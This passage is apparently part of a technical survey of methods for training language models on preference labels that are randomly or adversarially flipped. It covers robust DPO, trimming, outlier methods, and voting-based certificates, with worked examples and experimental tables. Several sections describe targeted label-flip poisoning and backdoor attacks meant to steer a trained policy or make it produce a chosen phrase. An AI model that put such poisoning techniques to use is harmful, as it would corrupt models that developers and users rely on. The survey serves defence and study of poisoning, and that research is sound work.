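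because $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. Averaged over the flips, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss on the labels people meant to give. Nothing in this argument depends on the form of $\ell$, so Chowdhury and colleagues also apply the correction to reward models and to other preference losses.

### The correction on two responses

If a share $\tilde p$ of the labels favours A, robust DPO fits the gap that ordinary DPO would fit to a share of

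$$\frac{\tilde p - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose 80% of labelers prefer A in the flu comparison and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, which leaves 68% for A.

| Loss | Assumed flip rate | Share for A that the fit matches | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none | 68% | 0.75 |
| Conservative DPO | 20% | 60.8% | 0.44 |
| Robust DPO | 10% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| Robust DPO | 20% | 80% | 1.39 |
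| Robust DPO | 30% | 95% | 2.94 |

Conservative DPO in effect flips the labels a second time. Its advantage is that it keeps gaps finite even if every label agrees, capping them at the same level as random flips at the assumed rate would.

With robust DPO, overestimating the flip rate is worse than underestimating it in this example. Assuming 10% recovers part of the lost gap, while assuming 30% makes the gap more than twice its true size. Above 32%, the corrected share exceeds 100% and the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss also has no minimum at any positive assumed rate when a pair has only one label and shares no parameters with other pairs. In practice, shared parameters and a limited number of training steps have to keep the gap from growing too large.

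Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows the rate, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation when the developer doesn't.

For a single pair, a corrected share between 0 and 1 leaves the same response ahead, so the correction changes little if the penalty weight is small and the reference policy is neutral. It matters more when the outcome depends on the size of a gap. In the earlier refusal example, a tenth of the labels were flipped and the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ refused only 8% of the time. An exact correction would bring this back to 91%.

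### The cost in data

In robust DPO, one flip changes a comparison's loss by $g/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so random flips give the loss a variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,g^2.$$

This is $0.44g^2$ at a flip rate of 20%, $6g^2$ at 40% and about $25g^2$ at 45%. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded if the loss isn't divided by $1-2\varepsilon$. But the average loss then shrinks by the same factor, so the noise is just as large relative to the signal.

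The table shows the effect of flips on 100 labels when 80% of labelers prefer A. Its last column comes from Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee, under which flips multiply the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

| Flip rate | Expected share for A | Standard error of the corrected share | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 4 points | 1 |
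| 20% | 68% | 8 points | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 12 points | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 25 points | 25 |
| 45% | 53% | 50 points | 100 |

Strong preferences are hard to recover even at low flip rates. In the refusal example, 99.9% of labelers prefer the refusal, and a 10% flip rate reduces its expected share to 89.92%. With 1,000 labels, the observed share will be 90% or higher about half the time by chance. The corrected share is then at least 100%, and the fitted gap is infinite.

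The guarantee itself concerns log-linear policies with $d$ features trained on $n$ comparisons. If the comparisons cover every feature, then with high probability the policy's average true reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is large if the reference policy's responses barely vary along some feature that another policy could exploit, and $\gamma$ is tiny if the policy can represent nearly unanimous preferences. More data always shrinks this bound, so random flips at a known rate slow learning but don't prevent it.

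### Errors that are not random

The correction always moves the share away from one half, even if manipulation has pushed it to the wrong side. Suppose manipulation has lowered the share for A from 80% to 45%. Correcting for 20% random flips lowers it further, to 42%. At $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference odds, the policy produces A 12% of the time without the correction and 3% with it.

A developer who knew that someone had changed 35 of every 80 labels for A could undo this by dividing the observed 45% by 45/80. But that requires knowing which response the manipulation favoured.

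The correction can also amplify a bias when no majority is wrong. In the earlier example with two features, correctness and length, reversing 40% of the labels in one half of the data gave length a spurious weight of 0.57. Correcting for a 10% flip rate everywhere raises the two observed shares from 56% and 80% to 57.5% and 87.5%, and raises the weight on length to 0.82. Correcting for the true average rate of 20% raises the second share to 100%, so the fit has no finite solution.

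### Letting the error rate vary

To avoid this, a loss needs a separate flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each comparison. Two recent methods start from the exact likelihood of a possibly flipped label,

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(g_i) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-g_i)\big].$$

Chowdhury and colleagues reject the version with a single rate because its average value differs from that of the clean loss. With two responses and unlimited data, however, it has its minimum at the correct point, the same corrected share as robust DPO. It is also less sensitive to labels that contradict the model. At $\varepsilon_i = 0.1$, if the model gives the labelled winner a 1% chance of winning, the comparison gets a gradient weight of 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO.

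In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) predict $\varepsilon_i$ from features of the comparison. Their flipping-aware DPO uses a logistic regression on the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implied rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the policy. A comparison with a predicted flip rate of one half has no influence, and one with a higher rate counts as if its label were reversed.

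They prove that with the right flip rates, the loss has the same minimum as training on clean labels. They also prove that the regression converges to the right flip rates if the policy's preferences are already correct. Because each proof assumes that either the flip rates or the preferences are already correct, neither guarantees that alternating training will get both right.

The features are also the same whichever response won, so they record how much the lengths differ but not whether the longer response won. A regression on length alone can therefore learn that labelers make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that they favour long answers. In the two-feature example, it would give both halves of the data the same flip rate.

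*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own weight $w_i = 1-\varepsilon_i$ without using such features, and penalises weights below 1. A comparison keeps full weight if the current model agrees with its label or contradicts it only mildly. A stronger contradiction lowers the weight, and with some settings the weight reaches zero, which reverses the label.

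The sparse-outlier method of Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, also relies on contradiction. It adds a shift $\delta_i \ge 0$ to each gap, at a cost of $\lambda$ per unit:

$$-\log\sigma(g_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,\delta_i.$$

The best shift is zero unless $g_i$ is below $\ln(1/\lambda - 1)$, in which case the shift equals the difference between them. The comparison's gradient weight is then exactly $\lambda$, the maximum for any comparison. With $\lambda = 0.8$, for example, the method flags a label as an outlier when the model gives the labelled winner less than a 20% chance.

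Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the fitted reward is at most of order $(s+m)/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels and $m$ the number of prompt-response pairs. This bound shrinks to zero only if the share of corrupted labels does too, which rules out a constant error rate such as 5%. The theorem sets $\lambda$ to 1 in the notation used here. At that value the cap never takes effect, so the guarantee applies equally to ordinary training.

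Luo and colleagues allow a constant share of labels to be flipped. For a linear model whose preferences become clearer as the data grow, they prove that their method still finds the right direction for the reward weights and identifies the clear-cut flips, provided the initial DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction. They acknowledge that even a minority of flips can pull that fit the wrong way if they are tied to a feature, and that their method then stays near the wrong fit. In that case, the labels that contradict the model's learned bias are the correct ones.

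### An error or an unusual preference?

A label that contradicts the model may be sincere. Suppose 80 of 100 labelers prefer A, and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. B then gets 26 labels, of which 18 are sincere and 8 are flips, so distrusting labels for B would mostly discount people who really prefer B. If 99 labelers prefer A, B gets about 11 labels, and distrusting them makes sense because roughly 10 are flips.

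Luo and colleagues show that this limit applies to any method with one label per comparison. Suppose a developer knows the true reward gap $g$ and wants to tell whether a label was flipped, when flipped and unflipped were equally likely in advance. The best test is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|g|})$, which is 20% when labelers split 80–20. A developer can identify every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons if every gap is slightly larger than $\ln n$. For 20,000 comparisons, that means a gap of about 10, at which fewer than one labeler in 20,000 would prefer the lower-reward response.

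Correct labels on a whole topic can also look like errors. Labelers might prefer detailed answers in general but short, calm ones when a user is in distress. If few comparisons involve distress, a model that has learned to reward detail contradicts those labels, and the method discounts them. Bukharin and colleagues treat something similar as an advantage. Their method can set data aside as outliers where the true reward changes abruptly, which improves the fit elsewhere. It does not improve the fit in that region, which may be the most important one for safety data.

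Flipping-aware DPO can make this mistake for a whole class of comparisons. If sincere disagreement is common on long answers, the regression may fit it as a high flip rate and discount those labels.

### Tests with synthetic flips

The researchers have mostly tested these losses by flipping labels themselves. The table compares each method with ordinary DPO on the same flipped data.

| Method | Data and model | Flips | Measure | Ordinary DPO | Method |
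|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | IMDb film reviews, GPT-2 Large | 40%, random | Positive sentiment, from 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Conservative DPO | IMDb film reviews, GPT-2 Large | 40%, random | Positive sentiment, from 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO | UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30%, random | Wins against DPO on unflipped labels | 34.5% | 40.0% |
| Conservative DPO | UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30%, random | Wins against DPO on unflipped labels | 34.5% | 29.9% |
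| Reliability-weighted DPO | UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30%, random | Wins against DPO on unflipped labels | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 40%, by features | Wins against the reference model | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 40%, by features | Wins against the reference model | 35.4% | 59.0% |

The first four rows fit the theory. Robust DPO recovers some or all of the performance lost to label errors when given the true flip rate, and conservative DPO does worse than no correction.

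The result for reliability-weighted DPO is harder to interpret. It beat DPO trained on unflipped labels, and still won 52.8% of the time when no labels had been flipped. Its weights flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, did just as well on average, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from something other than repairing labels.

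The gain also depended on training for two passes through the data. With one pass, the win rate of reliability-weighted DPO fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped.

In simulations where the true reward weights were known, Luo and colleagues' method had an average relative error of 0.38 under random flips, compared with 0.41 for robust DPO and 0.63 for ordinary DPO. All the methods found nearly the same direction for the weights, as expected when flips only shrink gaps. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, no method recovered the direction at a flip rate of 40%.

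Xu and colleagues report the largest gains, but under favourable conditions. They generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that their method fits, and flipped every label whose predicted flip probability reached 0.8. To make the test harder, they gave their method only the length features. Even so, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked clean UltraFeedback pairs more accurately after training with 40% of labels flipped (70.8%) than with 10% flipped (67.2%), which suggests that the flips were easy to predict.

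Bukharin and colleagues tested label errors that are harder to correct on three simulated robots. In one test they reversed the labels on the clearest pairs, where the true rewards differed most. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the running robot HalfCheetah earned 9% of the return it would have earned by training on the true reward. The sparse-outlier method raised this to only 21%.

### Tests on real labels

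Two of the studies also trained on human labels without adding errors. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chowdhury and colleagues tried several assumed flip rates and got the best accuracy with 10%. Robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

Bukharin and colleagues trained the same model on HH-RLHF and on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with the reference model's on 800 prompts per task. The sparse-outlier method won 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. Each gain over DPO is less than two standard errors if the verdicts on the two methods are independent. The method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude's verdicts matched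 flagged labels less often than other labels.

These labels contain real disagreement, but nobody knew which of them were mistakes. Agreement with Claude can't identify the mistakes, because a sincere minority view would also be marked wrong if Claude's preferences match the majority's. None of the four studies asked the labelers what they had meant or measured what happened to minority preferences.

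None of them tested an attacker trying to produce a chosen behaviour, either. PoisonBench tested robust DPO against backdoor attacks of this kind, and the correction made almost no difference.

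## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the labels to corrupt?

Loss corrections assume that errors follow a known pattern. Against an adversary, a developer may know only an upper limit on how many labels are wrong. Suppose 55 of 100 labels in the flu comparison favour A, and an attacker may have flipped up to 10 of them. The true count for A is then between 45 and 65. The labels can't narrow this range, because 45 true labels for A with ten flips in its favour and 65 with ten flips against it both produce the observed 55. At $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference odds, a policy trained on the clean labels could give A anywhere from 12% to 99.8% of the time.

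Each flip changes the lead by two, so if an attacker can flip up to $k$ labels, the observed winner is certain to be the true winner only if it leads by more than $2k$. A's lead of 10 is therefore safe against four flips but not five. An added comparison changes the lead by only one, so the same lead is safe against up to nine added comparisons.

If an attacker controls 10% of the labels, the true share for A can be ten percentage points above or below the observed share, no matter how large the dataset is.

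This uncertainty reduces the reward a developer can guarantee. Suppose the true share for A is either 60% or 40%, and in either case the attacker flips a tenth of the labels to produce an even split. The true rewards of the two responses differ by 0.41, but the developer cannot tell which response is better. Any policy they choose will earn at least 0.20 less in one of the two cases than always giving the better response would. For a small corrupted share $\varepsilon$, this unavoidable loss is about $2\varepsilon$.

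The problem is worse for topics with few comparisons. If only 2% of a dataset concerns drug interactions, an attacker who can flip 1% of all the labels can flip half of the labels on that topic. Even a unanimous preference in the resulting labels doesn't show what annotators preferred, because their original labels could have been evenly split.

### Corrupted links between items

Comparisons with other responses can sometimes settle a doubtful pair, because reward gaps add up in the Bradley-Terry model. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is possible. It treats items as points and compared pairs as links between them. The attacker knows everything and can add, delete or change links. To isolate the effect of the attack, the theorem assumes so many labels per pair that every uncorrupted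 link gives the exact preference probability.

The true scores can be recovered if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, honest links between the groups outnumber corrupted ones. In one of the paper's examples, seven links join five items, and the attacker corrupts the three that connect items 1 and 2 to the rest. This raises the scores of items 1 and 2 by 1.25 relative to the others. Under the true scores, item 5 is the favourite and beats item 2 60% of the time, but the new scores predict that item 2 wins 70% of the time. All seven links fit the new scores perfectly, so the attack can't be detected from the data.

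When the links are random, the threshold is about a quarter of each item's links, rather than half, because the attacker can divide the items into two equal groups. About half of each item's links then connect the two groups, and the attacker needs to corrupt just over half of those.

Agarwal and colleagues also give a practical algorithm that checks loops of links. The Bradley-Terry odds around any loop must multiply to one, so a loop that breaks this rule contains at least one corrupted link. In fairly dense random networks, the algorithm provably tolerates a constant share of corrupted links per item, but in sparse ones the share it tolerates shrinks as items are added. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) studies malicious voters instead of corrupted links.

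Preference datasets for language models usually have only two responses per prompt and one label comparing them. If each response had its own score, flipping that label would reverse the pair's ranking, and there would be no loops of comparisons to check for inconsistency. Any protection therefore has to come from features that different prompts share.

### A trimmed fit and a pessimistic policy

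In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), the reward is a linear function of $d$ such shared features. The attacker can inspect the $N$ comparisons and rewrite a share $\varepsilon$ of them, including the responses. The theory covers tasks with many steps, but the formulas below are for a single response.

The method has three stages:

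1. Fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights and the subset of $(1-\varepsilon)N$ comparisons that fit each other best. The algorithm alternates between fitting the weights and dropping the comparisons that fit worst.
2. Build a confidence set of all the weights that explain the data almost as well. Their average log-likelihood may fall short of the fitted weights' by up to

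$$6\varepsilon\sqrt{d} + \frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

   where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in that set, measuring reward relative to a reference policy.

Used alone, the trimmed fit could increase the error. With 55 labels for A and 45 for B, dropping the ten worst-fitting labels removes ten labels for B and raises the fitted gap from 0.20 to 0.45. If the attacker's flips favoured A, trimming moves the estimate further from the correct gap. The confidence set protects against this mistake because it also contains gaps that favour B.

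As $N$ grows, only the second term in the formula shrinks to zero. The final error likewise has one part that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and another that depends on $\varepsilon$ and remains no matter how much data the developer collects, provided the corrupted share stays the same.

How fast the remaining part grows with $\varepsilon$ depends on coverage. The last column leaves out all the other factors in the bound.

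| Coverage assumption | What the data must cover | Growth of the error | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every combination of features | Nearly $\varepsilon$ | 0.09 |
| Relative condition number | Every combination along which the best policy's responses vary | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |
| Generalised coverage ratio, together with the previous condition | The best policy's average features as well | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.10 |

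Under uniform coverage, the method needs only a single trimmed fit and no confidence set. "Nearly $\varepsilon$" means $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}$, so at 1% corruption the value is 0.09 rather than 0.01, hardly better than $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.1$. It improves clearly on $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ only when the corrupted share is much smaller.

The exponent of one quarter comes partly from the algorithm. To find the least favourable reward, the method needs the slope of the best achievable value, meaning how fast that value changes as the reward changes. In the second row, it has to estimate this slope from noisy values at nearby rewards. For the third row, Mandal and colleagues designed a planning algorithm that returns the slope directly.

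In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), Zhou, Wu and Orabona improve the result in the first row. When only labels are corrupt, their error grows in proportion to the corrupted share, divided by a measure of coverage. This matches how the unavoidable loss grows in the flu example. They also report that the original proof by Mandal and colleagues wrongly omitted a factor. The July 2026 version of the theorem contains a term that grows exponentially with the length of the features, which may be the correction.

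Similar limits hold when a system collects comparisons as it learns. According to *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), earlier work on linear problems proved that the total loss must grow at least linearly with the total amount of corruption. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that a standard method that weights all data equally can do much worse, losing about $\omega\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds with total corruption $\omega$. With 10,000 rounds, this is 100 times the corruption. Methods that give less weight to uncertain data can avoid the extra factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

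### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) also reduces the weight of some comparisons, but chooses them by how much damage a flip could do. In log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, $\beta$ times the difference in features $z_i$, and the length of this shift, $s_i = \beta\|z_i\|$, measures the damage. The length is the same whichever response won, so a developer can compute it before training, even from labels that an attacker has flipped.

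Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores $s_i$, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one ranked $r$ among the top $K$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/T}$, which approaches trimming as $T$ shrinks and ordinary DPO as $T$ grows. Neither method is designed to identify which labels the attacker flipped.

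Trimming changes the result even when every label is right. The proof therefore compares the gradient used in training with that of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset, and splits the difference in two. With $N$ comparisons, the difference is at most

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{bias from trimming}} + \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}},$$

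where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. The second term follows because at most $K$ flips survive, each shifts the gradient by at most $\delta$, and the loss averages over $N-K$ comparisons.

To bound the change in the policy using the error in the gradient, the proof assumes that training stays in a bounded region around the reference policy. The logistic loss flattens out far from that policy, and without enough curvature, a constant gradient error could push the trained policy further away at every step. If the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ in that region, the trained parameters stay within $\Delta/\mu$ of those from clean training, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\tfrac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$.

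This guarantee does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without a defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the bias term. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0.1. Trimming cuts the largest possible effect of 100 flips from 0.1 to 0.011, but may add a bias of up to 0.11. Trimming helps only if the actual bias is far smaller, which can happen when the removed comparisons push the model in the same direction as the others.

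Both methods also have a regularised version that adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ for moving the policy's parameters $\theta$ away from the reference. The bound on the parameters becomes $(\Delta+\lambda R)/(\mu+\lambda)$, where $R$ is the radius of the region. The penalty therefore reduces the attack's effect but adds its own bias.

### Where trimming helped

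The main test used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and a log-linear policy with 384 fixed text features, at $\beta = 1$. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, on the comparisons with the highest scores, or in a pattern chosen to steer training toward a target policy. They measured the KL divergence between the clean policy and each trained policy on lists of 100 possible responses. Lower divergence means less damage, but it does not measure the quality of the answers.

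| Method | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised Soft-Trim-K | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
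| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The test's design ensured that Trim-K would succeed in the middle column, because the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. The remaining degradation of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. Trimming clean data with the same $K$ causes the same degradation, while Soft-Trim-K causes a degradation of 0.007.

Trimming alone did harm against targeted flips. It removed 48,000 comparisons but caught only 42% of the flipped ones, so the share of wrong labels fell from 30% to 25%. It also removed many of the clean comparisons that were most informative for training the policy. The attack was not designed to evade trimming. If trimming had missed every flip, 43% of the remaining labels would have been wrong.

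Regularisation accounted for most of the improvement against the targeted attack, and trimming reduced the remaining divergence by 9%. To check whether the scores mattered, Yang and colleagues also removed the same number of comparisons at random. Trimming by score did better than random removal under the two deliberate attacks, but worse on clean data and with random flips.

Robust DPO, the correction for random flips, was the best method in the first column and the worst in the last, where it ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO. WDPO and KLDPO, designed for preferences that shift between groups or over time, did best against the targeted attack, but they were about 0.09 from the clean policy even when no labels were wrong. They may be stable partly because they learn less from comparisons, which makes them harder to mislead.

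A second test used 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets and varied the size of the targeted attack. It measured divergence on pairs of responses, so its figures cannot be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Regularised DPO | Trim-K | Regularised Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
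| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

At 5% corruption, the regularised methods moved the policy further from the clean one than the attack did. At 10%, they did about as well as DPO on the first dataset and worse on the other two. They clearly helped at 20% and 30%, but most poisoning experiments on language models corrupt 10% of the data or less.

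#### Misjudging the number of flips

The guarantee fails if $K$ is smaller than the true number of flips. Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and tested values of $K$ from 0% to 32% of the dataset. Regularised Trim-K stayed closer to the clean policy than DPO at every setting, largely because the penalty helps even when $K$ is zero. Unregularised trimming generally got worse as $K$ grew. On HH-RLHF, its divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32%.

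They also tried choosing $K$ by comparing the results with the clean policy on held-out data. For the two unregularised methods, this procedure selected no trimming in 16 of 18 cases. Developers couldn't use it in practice, since they don't have the clean policy.

#### A small nonlinear policy

The proof does not cover nonlinear policies. In these policies, the effect of a flip changes during training, so scores computed at the start become outdated. Yang and colleagues tested a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units. With 30% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for regularised DPO and 0.115 for regularised Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for regularised Trim-K to 0.106. The pattern matches the linear results, but the network had only 272 trainable parameters.

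### Certificates from voting

A developer can get a guarantee for real language models by splitting the data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divide the dataset into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every token. A corrupted comparison can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it. In the worst case, that model's vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, cutting the lead by two. A lead of at least $2k+1$ votes therefore guarantees the same token after any $k$ changes to the data. This is the same condition as in the flu example, with models in place of labels.

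An attacker may need to change more votes to make a particular token win than to replace the winner with any other token. Suppose 20 models cast 12, 5 and 3 votes for three tokens. Changing four votes could make the second token win, but the third needs five. Ghitu and Wicker give an algorithm that computes the minimum number of changes needed for a chosen token. A developer can use it to certify that an attacker with a given budget cannot make the models produce a specific harmful phrase.

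A test of the method on HH-RLHF with DPO used 20 copies of each of three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Ordinary voting certified the first token of 86–95% of answers against one changed comparison, but only 10–46% against nine. A second round of voting between the leading tokens raised the range for nine changes to 42–62%. Even then, the guarantee against nine changes covered only about one token on average.

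Nine changes is also the most that 20 voters can certify against, since even a unanimous vote leads by only 20. That is less than 0.01% of HH-RLHF's roughly 160,000 training comparisons. Using more voters allows larger certificates but leaves less data for each voter. A separate experiment trained models to choose software tools using imitation instead of preferences. Its 500 models, each trained on 100 examples, together certified the typical answer against 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. Running all 500 on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

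Voting also helped against an attack far beyond the certified range. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons using PoisonBench's content-injection attacks. In all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature, the ensemble showed the attacker's behaviour less often than a single model did. The largest drop was from 47% to 2%. The certificates cannot explain this, because every part of the data presumably contained poisoned comparisons. But each model in the ensemble was trained on only a twentieth of them, and may have learned the behaviour less well. Testing one model trained on a single part would show how much of the improvement comes from voting.

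These are ensembles of policies. In an ordinary ensemble of reward models, every member trains on the same comparisons, so a corrupted label can affect them all, and their agreement doesn't guarantee robustness to corrupted labels. Splitting the data among the reward models would give them the same kind of guarantee as the policies. It would not help with a bias that most labelers share, because every part of the data would contain it.

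### How far the theorems reach

The limits apply to full-size language models more readily than the guarantees do. If two different sets of true preferences produce the same data, a larger model cannot distinguish them using the comparisons alone. That would require outside information, such as what the model learned about antibiotics in pretraining.

Mandal and colleagues' guarantee requires a linear reward, and they tested the method only in a simulated grid world. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this kind of result to several agents but keeps the linear setting. In that setting, leaving out constants, the error bound in the third row of the coverage table is $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while rewards are at most $\sqrt{d}$. The bound is therefore informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/d^2$, which with 384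 features is about seven corrupted comparisons in a million.

The policy bound for Trim-K is similarly loose. In the main test, the kept comparisons spread their curvature over 384 directions, so $\mu$ is at most $\delta^2/1536$. With 30% of the comparisons removed, $\Delta$ is at least $1.03\,\delta$, and $\delta$ cannot exceed 2. The guaranteed limit on the KL divergence is therefore at least 300,000. The measured divergence never exceeded 0.34 for any version of trimming. The theorem shows what the error depends on, but its bound is too loose for a developer to use to certify a policy.

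Voting certificates do not require linearity or convexity, so they hold for neural networks of any size. They are the only guarantees in this section that anyone has computed for a language model trained on preferences, and they cover at most nine comparisons.
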